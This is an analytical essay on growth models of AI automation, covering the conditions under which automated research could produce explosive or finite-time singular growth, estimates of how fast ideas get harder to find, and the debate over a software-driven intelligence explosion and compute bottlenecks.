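Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published another proof, which OpenAI's model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in a conversation the previous month. He had suspected for years that a cleaner argument than Trammell's existed, and had come to regard the problem as a good test of AI models. The key step is a change of variables that removes each stock from its own equation. Define

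u = K^(1−α) and v = A^β

Then the two equations become

du/dt = (1−α) · s · v^(σ/β)

dv/dt = β · u^(aλ/(1−α))

The growth of u depends only on v, and the growth of v only on u. The product of the two exponents is γ. Write n for the exponent in the first equation and m for the exponent in the second. ChatGPT differentiated the second equation, used the first to eliminate u, and integrated. The result is that once v is large enough,

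dv/dt ≥ constant × v^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This inequality forces v to infinity in finite time if η is above one, which happens exactly when γ = mn is above one. The proof is short enough to check by hand, and its exponent agrees with the formula for ε above, since both give the same date when translated back into K.

There is also a repair that stays closer to the original method. Before multiplying the growth rates, raise the growth rate of K to the power aλ and the growth rate of A to the power 1 − α. K now cancels for any values of α and a:

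(growth rate of K)^(aλ) × (growth rate of A)^(1−α) = s^(aλ) · A^(σaλ − β(1−α))

The exponent on A is the left-hand side of the condition minus the right-hand side, so it is positive when the condition holds. While A grows at least as fast as K, the growth rate of A therefore exceeds a constant times a positive power of A, and this can last only a finite time before A becomes infinite. Using the powers β and σ instead cancels A, and in the same way limits the time during which K grows faster than A. The economy is always in one of these two states, so output becomes infinite in finite time.

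### What wear changes

The proof in Jones's note leaves out depreciation, but the note remarks that a loss proportional to the capital stock cannot prevent a singularity. This is true when α is below one. Research only adds to A, and for any given A, capital moves towards the level at which investment equals depreciation. That level is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). If capital stays near it, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(σaλ/(1−α) − β), which rises with A whenever the condition holds. Growth therefore accelerates until depreciation hardly matters. This uses Trammell and Korinek's shortcut again, which is a good approximation here because capital is nearly proportional to output when growth is slow compared with depreciation.

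When AI workers do everything, output becomes infinite only if they are productive enough at the start or become so before they run out. Capital grows at the rate s · A^σ − δ, which is negative if each AI worker produces too little to replace itself as it wears out. The stock of AI workers then shrinks, research shrinks with it, and the economy may run out of AI workers before A has risen far enough to reverse the decline. Human workers could keep such an economy going, but the equation does not include them.

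Wear has a small effect on the date in the earlier examples. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and capital still grows by 10 percent after that loss, the 40-year date in the second row of the table falls to about 37 years. The date is earlier because wear takes a constant five points from the growth rate. When gross investment rises by a third, from 15 to 20 percent of the capital stock, capital growth rises by half, from 10 to 15 percent.

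### Buying research with output

Erdil and Besiroglu use a different model of research. In theirs, laboratories spend a constant fraction of output, and research effort is whatever that money buys:

growth rate of A = constant × Y^λ · A^(−β)

With σ equal to one, their condition for hyperbolic growth is

λ/β + α > 1

or r + α > 1. They take r to be about 0.32 for the United States, from the work of Bloom and colleagues, so α only has to exceed 0.68. They regard this as a cautious requirement, since Romer's replication argument suggests that α should be one when output can buy every input.

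Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + α > 1, differs from a·r + α > 1 only in leaving out a, but this can decide the result. If AI workers do three quarters of the goods tasks (α = 0.75) and half of the research tasks (a = 0.5), and r is 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's sum is 1.07, which means a singularity. The sum in the model of Aghion and colleagues is 0.91, which means that growth fades.

The reason is how human researchers enter the two models. Aghion and colleagues have a fixed number of them, and technical progress in the rest of the economy reaches the laboratory only by paying for more AI workers. When laboratories buy their research with output, each improvement in A directly raises what a given workforce, human and artificial, can supply to them. Substituting the production function for Y shows this:

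growth rate of A = constant × K^(αλ) · A^(σλ−β)

Ideas now help to produce ideas through the laboratory's budget, which offsets part of β. Replacing aλ with αλ and β with β − σλ in the general condition and simplifying gives σλ > β(1−α), which is the original condition with a = 1.

The two models therefore agree when AI workers can do all research tasks. This is close to the case Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, since they ask what follows from AI that can stand in for human workers generally. Their formula predicts a singularity too readily if some research tasks still need people. It even allows one without AI. If α is zero, so that people make all the goods, growth is still hyperbolic whenever λ exceeds β, because research in the model is limited only by spending, even when only people could do it. Growth economists call models in which research needs no scarce human input "lab equipment"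 models, and Trammell and Korinek describe the assumption as convenient but unrealistic.

The variant also brings the date forward. Its excess exponent is

ε = (σλ − β(1−α))/(σ(1−λ) + β)

With σ, λ and β equal to one, this is α, twice the value in the earlier table. An economy whose capital grows at 10 percent a year would reach its singularity after 10 years instead of 20 if α is 1, and after 20 instead of 40 if α is 0.5. In the variant, a rise in output increases research at once, whereas in the model of Aghion and colleagues the economy must first invest the extra output to build up its stock of AI researchers.

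### Exponential growth as the knife-edge case

With a constant human population, the equations produce steady exponential growth only if the two sides of the condition are exactly equal. Let α be 0.25, let σ and aλ be one, and suppose capital starts out growing at 10 percent a year. Growth is then constant if β is exactly four thirds. If β is 1, the singularity is 80 years away. If β is 2, then ε is −1/6 and the growth rate halves in 60 years, by which time capital is 64 times as large as at the start, compared with about 400 times under constant growth. Trammell and Korinek call this slower path power-functional growth, in which output rises in proportion to a power of time and its growth rate declines towards zero.

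Economists describe a result that needs an exact equality like this as a knife edge. Singularities, on the other hand, occur throughout a whole region of parameter values, and a small error in α or β does not remove one unless the economy is close to the boundary. It is tempting to conclude that steady growth is the odd case and explosion the natural one. But the knife edge comes from holding the human population constant. If the numbers of workers and researchers both grow at the rate n, every economy below the threshold settles into exponential growth, with

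growth rate of A = λ·n/(β − σaλ/(1−α))

When AI workers do no research, a is zero and the long-run growth rate of ideas is λ·n/β. With population growth, steady growth occurs across a range of parameter values, and automation moves an economy through that range towards the boundary. Suppose AI workers do half the goods tasks, population grows by 1 percent a year, σ and λ are one and β is 2. The long-run growth rate of ideas is then 0.5 percent a year if people do all the research, 1 percent if AI workers do half of it, 5 percent if they do 90 percent and 10 percent if they do 95 percent. If AI workers do all the research, the economy is on the boundary, where growth would be steady with a constant population but population growth causes a Type I explosion.

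The economy approaches these rates over time, and very slowly near the boundary. Suppose people do all the research, so that ideas grow by 0.5 percent a year, and AI workers then take over 95 percent of the research at once. The growth rate of ideas then rises toward 10 percent, but it takes almost 120 years to reach 1 percent.

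## Does the result hold if ideas keep getting harder to find?

Unless AI workers make all the goods, the condition for a singularity, a·r + α > 1, depends heavily on r, and therefore on how fast ideas get harder to find. Theory does not determine the size of β, and economists' estimates range from slightly below zero to above three.

### How fast research productivity falls

Research productivity is the output of new ideas divided by the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated it for the whole US economy and for several narrow fields. They define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady exponential growth. In most of their cases, the output of ideas is therefore a growth rate, and if it takes twice as many researchers to achieve the same growth rate, research productivity has halved.

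"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that additional workers, machines and buildings do not explain. It concludes that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate, which means that research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year. The number of transistors on a processor grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning, so research productivity in chips fell by 6.5 percent a year. For cancers and heart disease, the paper measures progress by the years of life that research saved, and finds that research productivity fell by factors ranging from 1.2 to 25.3.

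The exponent β measures these declines relative to how much technology improved in the meantime. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 1.16 million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, and since 18 is about 1.16 million to the power 0.21, β for chips is about 0.21. The estimate for the whole economy is 3.1, because research productivity falls almost as fast there as in chips, but technology improves by less than 2 percent a year instead of 35. With β at 3.1, each doubling of A makes a researcher's contribution to growth between eight and nine times smaller.

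Corn lies in between. According to an essay in an OECD book, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Yield growth therefore fell from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent. A constant yearly gain from constant research effort corresponds to a β of exactly one.

| Field | Unit of idea output | Fall in research productivity | β |
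|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | Percentage growth of productivity | Half every 13 years | 3.1 |
| Corn, 1980–2008 | Percentage growth of yields | About a third | 1 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth of transistors per chip | 18-fold | 0.21 |
| Cancers and heart disease | Years of life saved | 1.2- to 25.3-fold | Not comparable |

The condition for a singularity depends on the whole-economy figure, because A in the model raises the output of everything. Bloom and colleagues calculated that figure for a different reason. Research on each existing product may run into diminishing returns while new products keep appearing, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, and studying one product at a time would miss this.

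### Disputes over the measurement

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold, because chips now gain far more transistors in a year than early chips did. We can't tell from the transistor counts alone which unit is right. Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues switched units, using percentage growth for crops, whose yields grew linearly, and added years of life for medicine.

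This is a fair complaint about a paper that claims to find the same pattern everywhere, but it matters much less for the singularity. Both versions of the chip result imply the same β. If ideas add a fixed number of transistors, research productivity is proportional to A^(1−β), and 64,197 is 1.16 million to the power 0.79, so β is again 0.21. In the growth models, A also has to be something that raises output. Measuring A by its square root would double both β and σ, leaving the condition and the date unchanged. The medical figures do not enter the condition because the formula for output does not contain life expectancy.

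Guzey and colleagues' other main objection, that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation, is harder to dismiss. Total factor productivity is whatever remains after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs, so it also changes when factories stand idle or when investment goes to badly run firms. If research caused only half of the measured growth in productivity, β would be 6.2 instead of 3.1. If the statistics missed half of the true improvement, β would be about 1.55.

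Other estimates differ more sharply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews a 2023 paper by Klüppel and Knott that puts β between −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that past ideas make new ones slightly easier to find. But Klüppel and Knott also find that λ is about −0.1, and blame the fall in research productivity on the way firms organise research. Taken literally, a negative λ means that firms could find more ideas by employing fewer researchers, and that adding AI researchers would slow discovery. It is hard to believe that this holds for every number of researchers. The estimate more likely reflects bad management in the period they studied, so it tells us little about what AI researchers would do.

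Almeida and colleagues also describe work by Ang and Madsen, who used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and found a β of only 0.02. Their equation uses research effort per product, with population standing in for the number of products. A larger economy has more researchers but also more products for them to improve, and the two effects roughly cancel. Whether AI would produce a singularity then depends on what determines the number of products. If it follows the human population, AI researchers could concentrate on a fixed list of products and growth would explode easily. If it follows the total workforce, including AI workers, research effort per product never rises. The stock of ideas then grows almost steadily, and an economy run by AI workers has a Type I explosion. The human population and the workforce grew together over the period studied, so the data can't show which case is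 right.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, add research equipment to the idea production function, using US data from 1968 to 2019. They find that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1 percent a year. A later version, *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (2023), measures ideas by patent applications, but a count of patents doesn't show how much each one adds to output. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research equipment, 0.7 to 0.8, is more useful here. It implies that a shortage of laboratories would hold back any number of AI researchers, though an economy that invests in both laboratories and AI workers avoids this particular shortage.

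The most recent estimate is in *The Productivity Paradox* (2026), by the fund manager GSFM. Median research productivity across 1,218 US firms falls by 10 percent a year from 1975 to 2024, while research spending rises by 6 percent a year. That is twice the decline Bloom and colleagues found for the economy, but it describes the typical firm, and new firms replace ageing ones. GSFM also gives a fall of almost 40 percent a year for Apple from 2005 to 2024, despite a ninefold rise in research spending. Over 19 years, even allowing for the extra spending, this would mean that Apple's yearly output of ideas had shrunk to roughly a thousandth of what it was. The estimate is more likely to reflect the unit of measurement than a real decline of that size in Apple's research.

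None of these re-estimates gives a better whole-economy value for the equations than 3.1, though the true value could easily be half or double that.

### The condition with measured numbers

If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, r is 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use. Their threshold for α when AI workers do all the research is therefore 0.68. The usual value of α today is about one third, so AI research alone would bring α + r only to 0.66, short of the required 1.

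The dates in the next table come from putting each β into the formula for ε and are not published forecasts. The calculation assumes that σ and λ equal one, AI workers do all the research, there is no depreciation, and K initially grows at 10 percent a year.

| β | α must exceed | Years if α = 1 | Years if α = 0.9 | Years if α = 0.7 | Years if α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.35 | 26 | 30 | 48 | Never |
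| 3.1 | 0.68 | 41 | 59 | 586 | Never |
| 6.2 | 0.84 | 72 | 189 | Never | Never |

If K initially grew by 30 percent a year, the 41 years would become 14. The figure of 586 years is useful as a sign that an economy with α at 0.7 is very close to the boundary, but not as a date. A β of 3.4 would remove that economy's singularity altogether.

With α at one third and β at 3.1, an economy that automates all of its research would grow quickly at first, but its growth would then slow. If the human population is constant, the growth rate of K halves in about 38 years, by which time K is 14 times as large. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating all research only roughly doubles the long-run growth rate of ideas, from 0.32 percent when people do all the research to 0.62 percent.

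Falling research productivity raises the threshold for α and delays the singularity, but no finite β prevents it when α equals one. At a β of 3.1, the AI workforce then has to become 17 times as large for A to double, which also doubles the workforce's growth rate. If the workforce starts out growing by 10 percent a year, this takes about 20 years. The next 17-fold increase starts from 20 percent a year and takes 10 years, and the one after that takes 5. A higher β makes each step longer, but each still takes half as long as the one before. If β were 30, the singularity would be 310 years away.

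### Could the ideas run out?

Aghion and colleagues raise an objection, which they call search limits, to their own result. AI may be far better at finding ideas, but it doesn't increase the number of ideas there are to find. If few good ones remain, faster search will only find them sooner.

A constant β implies that ideas keep getting rarer but never run out, because enough extra research effort always produces another doubling of A. Suppose instead that A can never exceed ten times its present value. If AI workers do everything, K then ends up growing at a constant rate, as in the AK model, and output never becomes infinite. But in the example where β is 3.1 and the singularity is 41 years away, the economy would follow the path to the singularity for 37 years before A reached its limit. K would by then be growing at 100 percent a year and would continue to grow at that rate, which no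 economy has ever experienced.

β could also rise as technology advances. Suppose that each equal step in A, instead of each doubling, cuts research productivity by the same factor. Since the steps within each doubling become more numerous, β rises in proportion to A. An economy where AI workers do everything would then have only a Type I explosion.

The historical record is too short to tell a constant β from a rising one. A β of 3.1 implies that A grows about 1.7 percent a year, which doubles it every 40 years. A century of data therefore covers fewer than three doublings. A singularity requires infinitely many, so predicting its date means extrapolating far beyond the data.

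There are also reasons to think the supply of ideas is very large. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, argue that growth can continue because existing knowledge can be combined in so many ways. A chemist with 100 ingredients can make more than 10^30 different mixtures by choosing which ones to include. Almost all of them are useless, so the hard part is finding the few that are useful. On this view, the difficulty of search limits growth, and AI could make search much easier. I find this more persuasive as an argument that ideas won't run out soon than as evidence for a low β, because researchers have always had this enormous space to search and their measured productivity fell anyway.

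The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. If every improvement takes more work than the last, we should not expect a self-improving system to accelerate for long. But the growth models already include these diminishing returns, as a β above zero and a λ below one, and some economies in the table explode despite a β of 3.1. To refute the result, a critic would have to show either that returns diminish too fast for the condition to hold or that β rises without limit.

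Thorstad is right about AI that does research in an otherwise human economy, because the measured β of 3.1 is far too high for that loop to sustain itself. Goldschlag and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, point to a "puzzling disconnect" in the usual argument that more researchers bring more growth. People now apply that argument to the "country of geniuses" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects from AI. Jones's model helps explain the disconnect, since a larger research staff does not raise long-run growth in it. With β at 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in researchers would eventually leave A only about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

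### Would AI researchers carry the burden of knowledge?

One explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers have more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In his account, the success of past research means each generation has to master more before it can add anything, so people study for longer and specialise more narrowly. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a paper on the controversy, describes his work as influential and much cited.

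AI might avoid much of this burden. Every human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, but a developer trains an AI model once and can then run any number of copies, so the learning becomes a nonrival idea. A copy can also know several fields at once, which a human specialist can't. But a model that holds more knowledge may be larger and more expensive to run, and the burden would then take the form of a higher cost per AI worker.

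The β estimate of 3.1 combines the burden of knowledge with the depletion of easy-to-find ideas, and AI could reduce only the burden. If the burden accounted for half of β and AI removed it entirely, the first row of the table would apply. The threshold for α would fall from 0.68 to 0.35, and an economy with α at 0.7 would reach the singularity in 48 years instead of 586. An economy with α at one third would still fall just short of the threshold.

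AI could also make research less efficient. Almeida and colleagues cite a study of bioscience laboratories in which automation left researchers with more routine work, such as checking and standardising data and supervising robots. They also warn that AI may produce unreliable results and worsen duplication. Copies of one model may be especially likely to pursue the same idea at the same time. If λ were one half for AI researchers and β stayed at 3.1, a singularity would require α above 0.84, and with α equal to one it would occur after 82 years instead of 41.

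People may also keep doing some of the research. In a draft on AI as a tool for science, McHale and Oettl (2025) expect human judgment to remain integral to scientific productivity. How much this matters depends on α. With β at 3.1 and λ at one, AI workers must do more than 31 percent of research tasks for the result to hold if α is 0.9, but more than 93 percent if α is 0.7.

### Simulations of automated research

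Almeida and colleagues start from a formula of Jones's for an economy in which people make all the goods and AI does a share a of the research:

growth rate of A = n/(β − a)

This is the earlier formula for long-run growth in an economy whose population grows at the rate n, with α set to zero and σ and λ to one. The growth rate increases without limit as a approaches β. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, a summary of the argument on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of a β of 0.1, where automating 10 percent of research jobs would be enough to produce infinite growth. But a cannot exceed one, its value when all research is automated. With β at 3.1, full automation offsets less than a third of β and raises the growth rate of ideas by about half, from 0.32 to 0.48 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent. This offset follows from the model's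 algebra, and Almeida and colleagues simulate the possible effects of automation without measuring its effects to date.

Almeida and colleagues' main simulation has two kinds of ideas, general technology and AI. Each kind makes researchers working on the other more effective, and the number of researchers grows with the population. They set λ to 0.8 for both kinds. They set β to 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, using the chip industry as a stand-in for AI. When the population grows by 1 percent a year, annual growth settles at 1.6 percent for general technology and 5.2 percent for AI. When they use official projections of the US population, which show it shrinking later this century, AI ideas surge for about ten years and then slow down. They conclude that a growth explosion would need unlikely parameter values and is not imminent.

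The conclusion that growth does not explode is fragile. In the model, growth explodes if λ squared, which is 0.64, exceeds the product of the two βs, which is 1.24. The chip figures that Guzey and colleagues quote imply a β of 0.21, about half the value in the simulation. That lowers the product to 0.64, almost exactly the threshold for explosive growth. Both β estimates also assume that λ is one, since they come from dividing growth by the number of researchers. If the simulation also sets λ to one and uses the lower β, λ squared exceeds the product and growth explodes.

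In another of their simulations, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and the stock of general ideas shrinks by 1.6 percent a year. Their equations do not allow the stock of ideas to shrink, because research can only add to it. As the number of researchers fell, the stock's growth rate would fall towards zero without becoming negative.

The model also leaves out the mechanism that produces a singularity in the work of Aghion and colleagues. Output cannot buy more researchers, because all the researchers are people and AI only makes them more effective. In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could replace workers generally as science fiction. Their simulations therefore apply to an economy where AI is a tool for human scientists. Even there, the answer depends on how quickly ideas for better AI get harder to find, and the rate for chips is a poor substitute for that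 rate.

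## Can better AI software alone cause the explosion?

Economists have also estimated r directly for AI software, instead of using a figure for chips. Those estimates are relevant to a feedback loop that does not involve output, in which a company gets more AI workers by writing software that runs more of them on the chips it already owns.

### More workers on the same chips

Let C be the computing power that runs a company's AI researchers, and suppose it never changes. In this loop, A measures the quality of AI software: the number of AI workers of a given ability that one unit of computing power can run. The company then has C·A researchers. If AI does all the research on AI software, the idea production function becomes

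dA/dt = (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research staff, which makes discovery 2^λ times as fast, but it also makes ideas 2^β times as hard to find. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, A reaches infinity in finite time. If r is below one, the growth rate of A falls towards zero.

The amount of computing power affects the date of the singularity but not the threshold. With λ at 1.4, a company that moves half of its AI researchers' chips to serving customers cuts the growth rate of A by a factor of 2.6, so the singularity takes 2.6 times as long to arrive. The threshold shifts if the company moves a growing share of its chips away from research as its software improves. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that a singularity disappears if the share left for research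 shrinks at least as fast as A^(−(1−1/r)). With r at 2, the research share would have to at least halve each time A quadruples.

The software loop and an economy where output pays for AI researchers and people make all the goods both need r above one to reach a singularity. But the software loop is faster because better software increases the AI research workforce at once, without first turning ideas into output and output into machines. Starting from the same growth rate of ideas, the software loop reaches its singularity in 1/(1 + λ) of the time, or half the time if λ is one.

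World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economy that reinvests extra output in more computing power. If AI also makes the goods, such an economy reaches a singularity for any β, while better software on a fixed set of chips leads to a singularity only if r is above one.

### Estimates of r for AI software

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort. If quality grows at a steady rate while effort also grows steadily, the idea production function implies that

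r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson (2025) make this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They measure effort by the number of human researchers in a field. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above one. They conclude that AI that fully automated its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even with no extra computing power.

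In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of published papers, following earlier work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho, and fitted λ and β by Bayesian inference. The central estimates of r are above one for all three and highest for language models, but the ranges are wide, and Ho and Whitfill say they extend both above and below one.

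Paper counts leave out much of the research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. The growth rates below are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means a quantity triples in a year.

| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
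| Growth of software efficiency | 1.1 a year | Training efficiency of language models |
| Growth of computing power | 1.3 a year | OpenAI's spending on computing |
| Growth of research staff | 0.85 a year | OpenAI's headcount |
| Weight of computing power in research effort | 0.67 | Its share of research spending |

Effort therefore grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. On this measure, the loop falls just short of sustaining itself. With the same data, r is 1.3 if only the staff counts as effort, so much of the disagreement over r is about whether to count computing power.

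The margin is also small compared with the likely errors. If effort grew by 1.05 a year instead of 1.15, r would be above one. Ho and Whitfill think the 1.15 estimate may well be too high, because academic researchers also contribute and their numbers and computing power probably grow more slowly than OpenAI's. They also had to assume a constant rate of software progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

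*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), uses r to estimate how fast AI progress could become. According to Dong Jing's (2026) report on the paper for Wallstreetcn, its central estimates of r are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three fields of AI research.

These numbers are not independent of the earlier ones. According to Li and colleagues, the modelling by Chan and colleagues builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and its authors include Eth and Davidson. The case for an r above one depends largely on one small body of data.

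### How fast the software loop could run

Li and colleagues quote central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the supplement to Chan and colleagues, which make r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. If software quality starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the singularity is 16.65 months away, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast. The next table varies r while keeping β and the starting rate the same, and gives the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

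| r | ε | Months to the singularity | Months until progress is 10 times as fast | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 129 | 116 | 6 × 10^19-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 32 | 29 | 89,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 | 15 | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 7 | 6 | 13-fold |

An r slightly above one is enough for a singularity in the equation but not for a dramatic acceleration of growth. If r is 1.05, growth would accelerate tenfold only once the same chips could run 6 × 10^19 times as many AI workers (last column), and it would hit some physical limit long before then. If r is 1.9, software needs to become only 13 times as efficient for the same acceleration, about as much as language models gained in two and a half years at Ho and Whitfill's rate.

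Dong reports that Chan and colleagues estimate progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. This fits the equation, in which progress reaches ten times its initial speed after 17 months if the first doubling takes exactly 4.5 months and λ and β have their central values.

GovAI's summary of the paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This is a weaker condition than a finite-time singularity, because a tenfold acceleration would meet it even if growth levelled off soon afterwards.

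### How λ can exceed one

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because the usual argument is that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which implies a λ below one. A λ above one could arise if a larger staff lets people specialise, or if one group's results make another group's experiments more useful. Large teams do benefit in these ways to some extent, but it is hard to see why the benefit would continue through many doublings.

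The likelier explanation is that the measure of effort omits computing power, which grew faster than staff at OpenAI. Suppose the true λ, for staff and computing power together, is exactly one. Effort then grew by 1.15 a year while staff grew by 0.85, so counting only staff would give a λ of 1.15/0.85, or about 1.35. Researchers would seem to have increasing returns when each simply had more chips. In the software loop the number of chips is fixed, so the extra returns that the model depends on would disappear.

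Better software may make AI workers more capable as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by making research effort proportional to A^c, for a constant c. If doubling A doubles the number of AI workers and makes each 30 percent more productive, effort rises 2.6-fold and c is about 1.4. A λ of 1 would then have the same effect as a λ of 1.4 with no gain in ability. However, Ho and Whitfill point out that there is very little evidence on how intelligence translates into research output. Most models include only the number of copies, but even unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have contributed little to research.

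Data from a period of steady growth can't determine λ and β separately, only their ratio. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 gives the same r as the values in the supplement and fits a steady record equally well, but it lowers ε from 0.39 to 0.28 and delays the singularity in Li and colleagues' illustration from 17 months to 23. An estimate of r can therefore be right about whether the loop explodes and still give the wrong date.

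### Too many researchers at once

The idea production function sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. According to GovAI's summary, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. With λ at 1.4, a thousandfold increase in staff would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress at the old rate would take 33 minutes. With λ at 0.5, progress would be 32 times as fast.

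Ho and Whitfill consider the lack of such a limit a serious flaw in the model. They argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries must be made in sequence. Jones's equation was also meant for economies where research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years.

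Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative from Phil Trammell, which combines research effort with the current quality of the software, A, and makes the two hard to substitute for each other. When the staff is very large compared with what the software can absorb, adding researchers achieves almost nothing, and the speed of progress depends only on A. A singularity can still occur if the maximum growth rate rises as software improves. If the maximum is a fixed percentage a month, A grows exponentially at best. Ho and Whitfill note that Trammell's version is harder to estimate, and no one has measured how the maximum growth rate changes as software improves.

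The objection therefore weakens claims about the first months after automation more than it weakens the claim that r determines the long-run path. Estimates such as the tenfold acceleration avoid the absurd result only because they start from a growth rate close to today's and leave out the sudden jump in staff. Each round of improvement also takes longer than the formula allows, but how much longer is a separate question about generation time.

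### Experiments that need computing power

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) split research effort into cognitive labour and computing power for experiments, and assume that λ is at most one. Better software can multiply the labour, but the number of chips is fixed. Whether software alone can cause the explosion then depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

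If the elasticity is above one, thinking can replace experiments. AI researchers could study old results or simulate an experiment instead of running it, and an explosion again requires r to exceed one. If the elasticity is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the experiments, so adding more AI researchers eventually adds almost nothing. Ho and Whitfill note that the argument for an explosion then fails whatever the value of λ/β.

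The intermediate case is an elasticity of exactly one. Let q be the weight of experimental computing power in research effort. Doubling the AI staff then raises effort by a factor of only 2^(1−q), and the condition becomes

(1 − q) · r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate q from the share of research spending that goes on computing, which they put at 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of two thirds. The central value cuts every estimate of r to a third of its size, which puts all of them below 1. For an explosion, r before this cut would have to be at least 3 instead of 1.

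Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If a researcher can run twice as many experiments on the same chips whenever A doubles, labour and experiments grow at the same rate. Neither then limits the other, so the elasticity of substitution no longer matters and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

In practice experiments may gain less than AI workers do. Suppose that when A rises by 1 percent, the number of experiments the chips can run rises by m percent. With an elasticity of one, the condition becomes

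r · (1 − q · (1 − m)) > 1

The table shows what this requires for three values of r.

| r | If experiments gain nothing (m = 0), q must be below | If q is two thirds, m must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 1.39 | 28% | 0.58 |
| 1.9 | 47% | 0.29 |

With an elasticity below one, the requirement is stricter. Effort grows only as fast as the experiments do, so m must exceed 1/r, which is 0.72 when r is 1.39.

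The dispute therefore depends on the value of m, which varies with the kind of experiment. A test on a small model needs less compute as algorithms improve, so m could be close to one. But some ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale, and checking for this takes a training run as large as the laboratory's chips allow. Better algorithms make the resulting model more capable but don't let the laboratory do more such runs, so m is near zero for these experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments to see how often results from small runs carry over to large ones. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. They would think an explosion less likely if most of the progress turned out to come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

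A loop that fails this test can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose r is 0.96, q is two thirds and m is zero, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, and computing power keeps growing at a rate of 1.3 a year for both experiments and AI workers. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at about 1.8 a year instead of 1.1. Efficiency would then improve sixfold every year instead of threefold, and this would continue for as long as the supply of chips kept growing. Growth would still be exponential rather than explosive, but an AI company would notice the faster pace within months.

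### Research sectors that feed one another

The software loop leaves out the effects of better AI outside software research. AI workers can also design better chips, and they can raise output, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model with several research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns. In the model's technological feedback loop, progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. In its economic feedback loop, higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

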